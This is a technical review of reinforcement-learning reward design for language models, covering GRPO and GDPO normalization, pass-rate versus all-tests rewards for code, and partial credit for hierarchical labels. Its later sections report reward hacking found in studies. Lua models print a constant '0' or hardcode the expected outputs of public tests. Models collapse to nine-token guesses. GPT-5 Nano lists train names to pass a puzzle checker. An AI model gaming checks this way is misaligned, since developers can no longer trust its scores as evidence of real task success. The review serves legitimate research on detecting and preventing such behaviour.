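All these rewards add their parts before GRPO compares the rollouts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that adding the parts first discards useful information. Suppose an output earns one point for the right format and one for a correct call, and a group has only two rollouts, A and B. The last column shows the advantages if the program normalizes each reward across the group before adding the results.

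| A earns | B earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | format | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| nothing | format and call | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| format | format and call | 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

GRPO gives the same advantages in all three cases, as it does in any group with only two different scores. With separate normalization, B gets a larger advantage when it is better in both respects. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, which preserves this difference. Because the weights are applied after the first normalization, a part with a small weight has a small effect even when it is the only one that varies within a group, whereas under GRPO the weight would cancel.

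GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although they state that it would. The normalized scores are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the same numbers with opposite signs for the second, so they add up to zero for each rollout.

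For tool calling, they used ToolRL's training data and reward, and trained each version five times. The table shows the averages on BFCL.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

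These gains of 1.7 and 2.6 points are more credible over five runs than they would be from a single comparison, though the table doesn't show the spread between runs. The version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format. This is probably because the format is worth one point while the score for the call ranges over six, so without the division, differences in format produce only small updates. *SAW* (2026) found that even under standard GRPO, the correctness reward on this task levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing.

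Liu, Dong and colleagues normalized only two rewards separately, one for format and one for the correctness of the call. They still added the scores for the tool name, the parameter names and the values into one sum, so their experiment doesn't show whether normalizing those three separately would help. Separate normalization wouldn't prevent credit leakage by itself, because correct arguments for the wrong tool would still earn their own positive advantage.

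Verma normalized several reward components separately in four runs, and none beat a single reward that counted the secondary components only when the answer was correct. Verma concluded that normalizing every component diluted the signal for correctness. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the evidence against the method is weaker than it would be from four completed comparisons.

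## Program tests: share of tests passed against all tests passed

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct one. Developers can turn the results into a reward in two ways. The all-tests reward is a final-only reward that equals 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward gives partial credit equal to the share of tests passed, so a program that passes 84 of 100 tests earns 0.84.

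Training problems often have enough tests for the pass-rate reward to distinguish finely between rollouts. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 100 tests per problem in LeetCodeDataset, a collection of programming exercises. When no rollout passes every test on a hard problem, the pass-rate reward can still rank the rollouts.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether this ranking leads to better models. The pass-rate reward brought no clear gain in any of their four comparisons.

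### Four comparisons with matched settings

Li and colleagues trained three open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). The training set had 3,521 Python problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 newer ones. Each run made 768 updates, or about 14 passes through the training set, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. The runs within each comparison differed only in the reward.

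They used GRPO for all three models. For the distilled model they also used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the average scores on the test problems.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-tests | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, all-tests | Pass@16, pass-rate |
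|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 was almost the same with both rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, which scored 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in every comparison.

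The evidence for a real loss is weaker than four matching results suggest. For the distilled model under GRPO, Li and colleagues list which test problems each version solved within 16 attempts. The all-tests version solved 15 problems that the pass-rate version missed, and the pass-rate version solved 8 that the all-tests version missed. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The four comparisons also use the same test problems, and there is only one reported run per reward in each setting.

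The two versions of the distilled model also learned to solve nearly the same training problems. Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. The versions agreed on 97% of the problems: both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. Only one version solved each of the remaining 97, with 52 solved by one and 45 by the other. If partial credit had helped the model learn to solve problems that it could not learn with the all-tests reward, the version trained with partial credit should have solved many that the other missed.

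Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods like GRPO and RLOO, which don't train a second network to estimate the expected reward. Such an estimate might distinguish the useful parts of a program from the rest. Li and colleagues also used the same training settings for every reward, so the pass-rate reward might do better with settings tuned for it.

### An early lead that faded

Under GRPO, the distilled model improved faster at first with the pass-rate reward, then lost its lead. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial successes when full solutions are rare. For example, if one of 16 rollouts passes 10% of the tests and the others pass none, its advantage under GRPO is +3.87, the same as a full solution would get in its place. Under RLOO, its advantage is +0.1, compared with +1 for a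 full solution.

The early lead may help explain why two other reports disagree. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, favours the pass-rate reward. After 100 training steps, the LiveCodeBench score was 61.0 with this reward and 59.2 with the all-tests reward. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's reasoning models, lists the pass-rate reward among its unsuccessful ideas. Over 250 steps with a 24-billion-parameter model, it cut the amount of data discarded for lack of varied rewards to a third, but the LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower.

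The Klear-Reasoner comparison may have stopped while the pass-rate reward was still ahead. But the models, data and batch sizes also differed, so the number of steps is only one possible reason for the different results.

### Many different scores, but little progress

The pass-rate reward would add little if programs tended to pass or fail all of a problem's tests together. Li and colleagues checked this with the distilled model and found that the scores varied enough to avoid this problem. Among the groups that gave a signal, 77.5% had three or more different reward values, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored between 0 and 1.

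They then examined whether the updates pushed the model towards correct programs. They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and looked at problems where none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. The experiment had three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to these problems. Li and colleagues kept the 392 problems for which they found a solution that passed every test, and used that solution as a reference.
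2. They calculated the GRPO advantages of the 16 failed programs from their pass rates and made one small update to the model.
3. They measured the change in the log-probability of the reference, Δ = log π_new(reference) − log π_old(reference). A positive Δ means that the model became more likely to write that correct program.

Δ was close to zero for most problems. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the reference to the group and gave it a reward of 1, Δ was noticeably more positive under both rewards.

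They repeated the update with one failed program at a time and plotted the results for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, updating on some programs made the reference more likely, while updating on others made it less likely. These effects largely cancelled when GRPO combined them.

This explains why the extra signal brought little benefit, but it doesn't show that the signal did harm. With the all-tests reward, all 16 programs would have scored 0 and Δ would have been zero. If the pass-rate reward does lower the final scores, part of the reason may be that, in groups that do contain a full solution, it can also reinforce programs that fail some tests.

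The contrast with the enlarged groups also results partly from the experiment's design, because making a rewritten version of the reference more likely will usually make the reference more likely too. The model could also have moved towards a correct program with a different design, which a comparison with a single reference would not detect. Finally, the experiment measures one update, while training makes hundreds, so small changes could accumulate or lead the model to a kind of program that later succeeds.

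### The matrix-product example

One problem in the study shows how a pass rate can be misleading. The input is a grid of whole numbers. For each cell, the program must multiply all the other numbers, divide the product by 12,345, and return the remainder. In a grid containing 2, 3, 4 and 5, the answer for the cell with 2 is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60.

One sampled program multiplied all the numbers in the grid together and then divided the product by the number in each cell. For the cell containing 2 in the small grid, this gives 120/2 = 60. In a large grid, the product is so large that the program runs out of time. It still passed 84% of the tests.

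Another program took the remainder after each multiplication, which kept the numbers small and the program fast, but it had a mistake in the last step and passed fewer tests than the slow program. If half the samples in a group were the slow program and half were the fast one, GRPO would give the slow program an advantage of +1 and the fast one −1, whatever the gap between their pass rates. The update would make the slow method more likely, even though it can't pass the large tests, and the fast method less likely. The all-tests reward would give both programs 0, so this group would not change the model.

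Li and colleagues reasonably present the fast program as the more helpful one, but the program needs more than a small repair. Its last step uses only the overall remainder and the cell's own number, which don't always determine the answer. Suppose a cell contains 3 and the only other number is either 1 or 4,116. The products, 3 and 12,348, both leave a remainder of 3, but the correct answers for the cell are 1 and 4,116. A correct program could keep running products of the numbers before and after each cell.

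The slow program can also be the less risky choice, so choosing it is a form of hedging. Suppose a model's attempts at a fast solution pass all the tests half the time and 10% of them the other half.

| Method | Average all-tests reward | Average pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0.84 |
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55 |

On average the pass-rate reward favours the slow method until the fast one succeeds more than 82% of the time.

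### How often the pass rate favoured the wrong program

To find out how common such cases were, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference and name the cause of failure. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on guesswork that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow.

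Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful programs in the group. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. Training would then make the harmful program more likely and the helpful one less likely.

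The first figure also means that the best helpful program scored at least as well in the other 63.5% of problems. The pass rate was a poor guide to progress, but by this measure it was clearly wrong in fewer than half of the problems.

The second figure would be high even for a fairly good score, because a group of 16 has many chances to contain such a pair. Suppose a group has five helpful and five harmful programs, and each helpful one independently has a 70% chance of scoring above the group's average, while each harmful one has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one harmful program scores above the average is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the probability that at least one helpful program scores below it is the same. Both happen in about 69% of such groups, even though the score usually ranks the two kinds correctly.

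The result also depends on the judge model, DeepSeek-R1. Its instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced its judgments. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Judge and instructions | Best harmful program passed more tests | Harmful reinforced, helpful discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 36.5% | 57.4% |
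| DeepSeek-R1, without the pass rate | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter rules for "harmful" | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4, four versions | 28.8% to 37.4% | 21.5% to 26.6% |

The first measure hardly changed, so it is the better evidence that pass rates often mislead. The highest result for the second measure is 57.4%, but an estimate of about a quarter is equally defensible.

### A passed test and a correct patent section

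A correct patent section is part of the correct answer. If the right code is H03L and the model answers H04L, it can keep the H and correct the rest. Knowing the section also narrows the choice of subclass.

A passed test shows that a program gave the right output for one input, not that it contains part of the correct program. Programs that pass the same tests may have nothing else in common. The slow matrix program passed 84% of the tests, but a model has to replace the program's method to pass the rest. Some programs pass tests without addressing the problem at all, for instance by printing a constant.

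The section is still imperfect evidence of understanding, because a model can guess it by luck or, as with the DNA patent, miss it through a sensible mistake. But getting the section right always brings the classification code closer to the correct one, while a program that passes more tests may be no closer to being correct.

The similar results for patents and programs therefore probably have different causes. On patents, correct answers were already common before GRPO began, so partial credit added little. On programs, partial credit gave a signal to groups without a correct answer, but that signal often pointed in conflicting directions.

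### Giving the harder tests more weight

A pass rate counts every test equally, although many tests may check the same easy thing. Wang and colleagues measured how easy the tests were for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one.

They illustrate the consequence with a problem that has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

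| Scoring | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Harder tests weigh more | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Also corrected for the number of similar tests | 0.135 | 0.41 |

The second row weights each test by e^(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of programs that pass it. The weight is about 0.15 for the easy tests and 0.67 for the hard ones. Program A still scores higher because there are so many easy tests. The third row divides each weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, which puts B ahead. The example assumes that B is closer to a correct program, though B also fails half the easy tests.

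Li and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea, taken from *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model. MiMo borrows from the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, sorting tests into difficulty levels and awarding points for each level. Its strict version is a gated reward, in which a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier ones. Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight without such a gate, and the distilled model reached 40.4% Pass@1 and 55.3% Pass@16, no better than with the plain pass rate. They caution that they may not have reproduced MiMo's reward exactly, because key details are not public.

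Correcting for the number of similar tests worked better in *Beyond Binary*. Qwen3-8B had up to four attempts at each problem and received the test results between attempts. The table shows Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench and on a set of competition problems from Codeforces.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| All-tests, ordinary GRPO | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| All-tests, with the new method's other settings | 30.6% | 34.7% |
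| Plain pass rate alone | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Corrected pass rate alone | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Plain pass rate and all-tests | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Corrected pass rate and all-tests | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the gain of 8.8 points on Codeforces over ordinary GRPO. About 3 of those points came without partial credit (second row). The corrected pass rate added the other 5.8, while the plain pass rate added only 1.1 when combined with the all-tests reward. Each version has only one result, but the results suggest that partial credit for programs can help when the all-tests reward remains and easy tests don't dominate.

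*RefineRL* (2026) sets the reward to the square of the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so a program that passes the first half of the tests and then fails earns 0.25.

### Tests that guard existing features

Easy tests cause more trouble when a model repairs software that already mostly works. Most of the tests then pass before the model changes anything, and check only that it doesn't break existing features. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on such repairs. Training collapsed early when the reward was the plain pass rate.

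If 95 of 100 tests already pass and the other five check the requested repair, a patch that changes nothing useful scores 95%. A patch that satisfies four of the five new tests but breaks six old ones scores 93%, so it earns a lower pass-rate reward than the useless patch. Xu and colleagues found that the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and that 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

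Their remedy merges tests that give the same results across the patches in a group. It weights each merged set by how many distinct kinds of patch fail it. In the example, the 89 tests that both patches pass get no weight. The six broken tests share a weight of 0.25, as do the four newly passed tests, and the one test that both patches fail gets 0.5. Each patch then scores 0.25, so doing nothing no longer scores higher.

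With this scoring, the model fixed 35.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 34.6% for the all-tests reward. On 266 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, it fixed 19.9%, compared with 16.5% for the all-tests reward. Xu and colleagues raised the scores to 38.3% and 20.2% by also giving credit for good intermediate versions of a patch. They trained with one random seed, so the gain of 1.2 points on the first benchmark could easily be due to chance.

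A gate is a simpler way to protect existing features. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that counts the new tests only if every old test still passes. A program that breaks one of 100 old tests gets a reward of 0, however many new tests it passes. Both patches in the example would score 0, so the gate removes the reward for doing nothing but gives no credit for the partial repair.

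### When the tests themselves are wrong

Under the all-tests reward, a single faulty test can leave a correct program with no credit. If one of 100 tests expects the wrong output, a correct program earns 0 under the all-tests reward and 0.99 under the pass-rate reward. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that partial credit improved LiveCodeBench results with two collections of tests, and that it gave a more robust signal when filtering of invalid tests was weak.

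This benefit was probably small in Li and colleagues' experiments, at least for the LeetCode problems, whose tests had been run against known correct solutions. Developers can also repair or remove faulty tests. *Klear-Reasoner* reports better results after its developers dropped problems that a strong model rarely solved, which they took as a sign of flawed tests.

### Partial credit first, then the all-tests reward

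The pass-rate reward helped early but lost its lead later, so training could start with it and then switch. Li and colleagues trained the distilled model with the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the all-tests reward for the remaining 512. The model reached 40.6% Pass@1 and 57.8% Pass@16, almost exactly the same as with the all-tests reward throughout.

The same two-stage reward made a large difference in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for them so that the model could not have seen solutions before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B wrote no correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle.

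| Reward | Result on the puzzle family |
|---|---|
| All-tests only | No progress |
| Pass-rate only | Pass rate rose for about 100 steps, but almost no program passed every test |
| Pass-rate, then all-tests | Nearly every puzzle solved |

After the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test for about 450 steps, and then the success rate rose suddenly. The first stage seems to have made full solutions just common enough to turn up in the second. If one program in 200 passed every test, about 8% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success, or roughly four of the 48 groups in each update. The all-tests reward could then reinforce those programs without rewarding partial solutions.

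The starting point probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues' trained models could solve about 77% of the training problems in at least one attempt, so the all-tests reward had many successes to reinforce, whereas it had none on the Manufactoria puzzles.

Even there, partial credit worked only when it led the model close enough to a full solution. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off. No program ever passed every test, so switching to the all-tests reward would have left the model with nothing to learn from.

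## When models learn to collect only the easy credit

Partial credit can harm training, because a model can learn to collect the easiest part of the reward and neglect the rest. This is a form of reward hacking, a term *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses when a policy's training reward rises while its performance on the true objective falls.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a training reward and a true goal a hackable pair if one policy scores higher than another on the training reward but lower on the true goal. If policies can mix their answers in any proportions, every pair is hackable except trivial ones, such as those in which one reward is constant. Almost every partial-credit reward is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether training moves a model towards the policy that does worse on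 the true goal.

Hedging counts as hacking only if the developer didn't want it. Answering C12N for the uncertain DNA patent is hacking if the goal is the exact subclass, but not if the goal is to send the application to the right department.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different definition, under which hacking occurs only if the trained policy does worse on the true goal than a base policy, such as the model before training. The same experiment can count as hacking under one definition but not the other.

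### Programs that print "0"

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used the all-tests reward. In a side experiment with Qwen3-4B and Lua, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The table shows the share of programs that passed every test.

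| Training | LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With the 0.2 credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With the 0.2 credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, the models' reward from the 0.2 credit rose faster than their reward from full solutions. They often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, but the models learned to write the expected outputs of those tests directly into the program. The researchers dropped both rewards.

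Printing "0" can earn a higher average reward than a serious attempt. Suppose a serious attempt solves the problem with probability p, crashes with probability c, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c), while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. The serious attempt has the higher average reward only if p is greater than c/4. With a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of crashing, it averages 0.18. Standard GRPO strengthens the incentive to print "0", because in a group without a correct program the 0.2 credit produces a full-sized update.

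The LiveCodeBench scores are weak evidence of harm. Two other full-credit-only runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, which overlaps with the partial-credit scores. The gap on the Codeforces problems is much larger, but that set has only 105 problems and the table has one full-credit run. The printed constants are more convincing evidence.

It is less clear that the models were maximising their training reward. Even if every failed program in the first run had earned 0.2, that model would have averaged about 0.31 on the Codeforces problems. The full-credit model would have scored higher if 30% of its programs had run and printed a wrong answer, which is plausible. The partial-credit models may have got stuck on the easy credit. They also solved more of the LiveCodeBench problems than the untrained model, which solved 11%, so this wasn't reward hacking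 on that benchmark by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

### A theorem about two rewards

Developers often add a second reward for a quality such as brevity. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues prove that adding the two rewards together can make a model abandon the main task, even if each is sensible. Their proof uses a mathematical model with a single prompt and three possible choices.

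| Choice | What it earns |
|---|---|
| Give up | nothing |
| Easy | always the easy reward, and also the main reward with probability η |
| Serious | both rewards with probability η; otherwise the main reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing |

The theorem covers any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same credit for either reward alone. Adding the two rewards with equal weights is an example.

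1. With probability η, the easy and the serious choice both earn both rewards, so they tie.
2. In the remaining cases, the easy choice always earns one reward, while the serious choice earns one with probability ρ.
3. The easy choice is therefore ahead on average by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of one reward.
4. As the easy choice becomes more common, it appears in more rollouts, and its lead grows. If η and ρ are both below 1, its probability approaches 1 from any starting point.

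For example, if η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and each reward is worth 0.5, the average reward is 0.55 for the easy choice and 0.505 for the serious choice. Yet the easy choice is correct 10% of the time and the serious choice 91%.

The theorem describes where training ends up, but not how quickly. In a simulation with these values, the easy choice took about 10,000 updates to reach a probability of 99%. With other values it took a million, far longer than most real training runs. The proof uses average updates for one prompt, while real training samples a few rollouts for each of many prompts.

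### Nine-token answers

The experiments show that the collapse can happen within an ordinary training run. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on maths problems, with a main reward for the correct final answer and a second reward that differed between two settings. In one setting, the second reward went to responses shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it imitated a faulty checker and went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows Pass@4.

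| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Plain addition | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 second reward | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Gated | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

When the correctness and brevity rewards were simply added together, the average response shrank to nine tokens, just enough for a boxed guess. In one example, the problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The model trained for correctness worked through the calculation and got the correct answer, 4, while the model trained on the summed rewards answered 1 without showing any work.

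The gated reward gives nothing for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one and 1 for a correct one that also earns the second reward. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered Pass@4 by about 5 points compared with the correctness-only reward, but cut the average response from 310 tokens to 175.

A smaller weight on the second reward was not a reliable substitute. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 down to 0.1 on the smaller model in the negative-answer setting, and every version eventually gave almost only negative answers. Lower weights only delayed this collapse, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight in any group without a correct answer. A weight of 0.1 did prevent the collapse for the larger model in that setting, but it failed with the brevity reward.

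Other simple changes failed too. Plain addition still collapsed without the division by the standard deviation, as did normalising each reward separately. Qwen3-4B scored 21.9% with a reward that required both correctness and brevity, probably because that reward gave no credit to long correct solutions.

The differences of 36 to 59 points between gating and plain addition on the larger model are too large to be explained by an unlucky training run. Whether they all count as hacking depends on the definition. In the brevity setting, Qwen3-4B still did better after training than the untrained model, 22.0% against 7.6%. However, the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so a length limit may have cut many of them off before the answer.

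### Does the theorem apply to nested labels?

The theorem is a reason for concern when an answer can earn the main reward without the easy one, as a long correct solution does. This can't happen with a hierarchical label if the program derives every level from the last code, because a correct answer of H03L then also earns the credit for H and H03.

In the two-reward model, this means that ρ is 0. The easy choice still wins, but it is correct exactly as often as the serious choice and gets the section right more often. If only correctness matters, Li and colleagues' condition for hacking is that ρ is greater than 0, so this case does not count as hacking.

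That result depends on both choices having the same chance of full success. A real model may have a safer answer that is less likely to be exactly right, and hedging can then still lower leaf accuracy.

Nesting didn't stop the Lua models from collecting only the easy credit either. Every program that passes all the tests also runs without an error, so the 0.2 credit for running was nested in the same way as the credit for a patent section. But a program that prints "0" earns the 0.2 on almost any problem, so a model can collect it without using the problem's text. No single patent code works this widely, since H03K earns credit only for patents in section H. The severity credit for billing codes is closer to the Lua case, because a model has only three statuses to guess from.

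### Slow progress beyond the easy level

Training can stall on near misses even when the reward doesn't favour hedging. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified form of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In each update, the push on an answer equals its probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the current average reward, with no further scaling. A common near miss can therefore gain probability faster than a rare correct answer.

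Suppose the correct code is H03L, and the policy answers it 1% of the time. It answers H03K 30% of the time and splits the remaining 69% equally among ten codes that earn nothing. With the patent weights, the average reward is 0.167.

| Answer | Probability | Push, partial credit | Push, final-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| H03K | 30% | 0.30 × (0.524 − 0.167) = +0.107 | 0.30 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.003 |
| H03L | 1% | 0.01 × (1 − 0.167) = +0.008 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = +0.010 |

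Under partial credit, the probability of H03K rises so much that the probability of H03L at first falls, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Under the final-only reward, the probability of H03L rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that a near miss can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the correct answer starts out rare enough.

Two assumptions limit how far this analysis applies to labels. First, it uses exact averages, so even an answer with a probability of 1% always contributes. At that probability, 92% of real groups of eight answers would contain no H03L, and the final-only reward would give no signal in them.

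Second, the theorem treats the answers as unrelated, so reinforcing one doesn't directly reinforce another. Shang and colleagues show that a near miss need not block progress if it is similar enough to the correct answer that their probabilities rise together. H03K and H03L share their section, their class and probably much of their justification, while a program that prints "0" shares almost nothing with a correct solution. This could be one reason partial credit seemed harmless on patents but harmful in Lua.

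Shang and colleagues also tested the idea with GRPO. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formatting instructions, for example to begin the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with the partial-credit reward but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, it tended to learn both with either reward.

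They also report the opposite outcome for some pairs in which one instruction was much easier. Models learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. So the starting probabilities are not enough to predict which reward will work. The instructions were also not nested, since a response can follow the harder one and ignore the easier one.

### Gating, and extra credit only when everything fails

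Gating works for brevity because a correct answer can be long or short. It also suits tool calls, where *MATCH* withholds credit for arguments if the tool is wrong. For a hierarchical label, a gate on the leaf removes all partial credit and leaves the final-only reward.

Gating adds almost no overhead if the developer knows which reward matters most. To choose the main reward automatically, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, measure how far each copy drifts from the original, and select the reward that caused the least drift. In every setting they tried, that reward was correctness. For a patent code, the leaf is the obvious choice, so the extra runs are unnecessary.

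*VeriGate* uses a second source of credit only when every rollout in a group fails the main check, which is common on hard problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed all eight attempts on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH dataset. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, it still failed all eight on 39.9%.

In these groups, a learned model with 7 billion parameters scores each reasoning step, and each step also gets credit for the scores of all later steps. In all other groups, only the main check counts.

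The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six maths benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final-only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, final-only | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, all groups | 10.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, failed groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, failed groups only | 27.8% |

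Restricting the learned scores to failed groups made the largest difference. Without that restriction, both ways of using the scores did worse than plain GRPO. When the multiplied scores were the whole reward, they rose quickly during training while correctness stayed nearly flat. Responses that received undeservedly high scores tended to be longer and have more steps.

The advertised gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7B model are averages of relative improvements. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Over half of the larger model's gain comes from solving one more AIME problem and apparently three more AMC problems, all from math competitions. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the smaller model's gain without a scorer. Running the scorer takes substantial computing resources, since it has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller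 model it helps to train.

A similar fallback for patents would take little compute because it needs no learned scorer. Training would use the final-only reward whenever a group contained the correct answer, H03L, and partial credit otherwise. Near misses would then earn no credit in groups with the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

However, the fallback wouldn't stop hedging. Some groups for the DNA patent contain only A01H and C12N. When the correct code is C12Q, every rollout in such a group fails, and the fallback then favours C12N because its class is correct. C12N would therefore keep its advantage in 60% of the groups that contain only these two codes.

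### Final-only rewards can accept bad answers too

A final-only reward removes the easy credit, but its quality depends on the accuracy of the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a pass-or-fail reward depends only on how often the checker accepts an answer, so training can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that passes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists known examples, including programs that pass only the visible tests and correct final answers reached through invalid reasoning.

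*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents such a case with logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker tests only whether the rule gives the right label for each train, so a list that names every eastbound train passes, although it contains no rule.

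Helff and colleagues detected the trick by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. On the hardest 250 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano gave 184 answers that passed the first check and failed the second, and it truly solved only 3% of the puzzles. The larger GPT-5 gave such answers on only four of the full set of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 Mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort but more than 80 at its highest.

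These comparisons can't establish the cause, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three openly documented OLMo models trained with RLVR never used the trick. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B with the same settings, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming check. With the ordinary checker, the scores on the two checks separated after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker had only one run, but the answers show exactly how the model exploited the ordinary checker.

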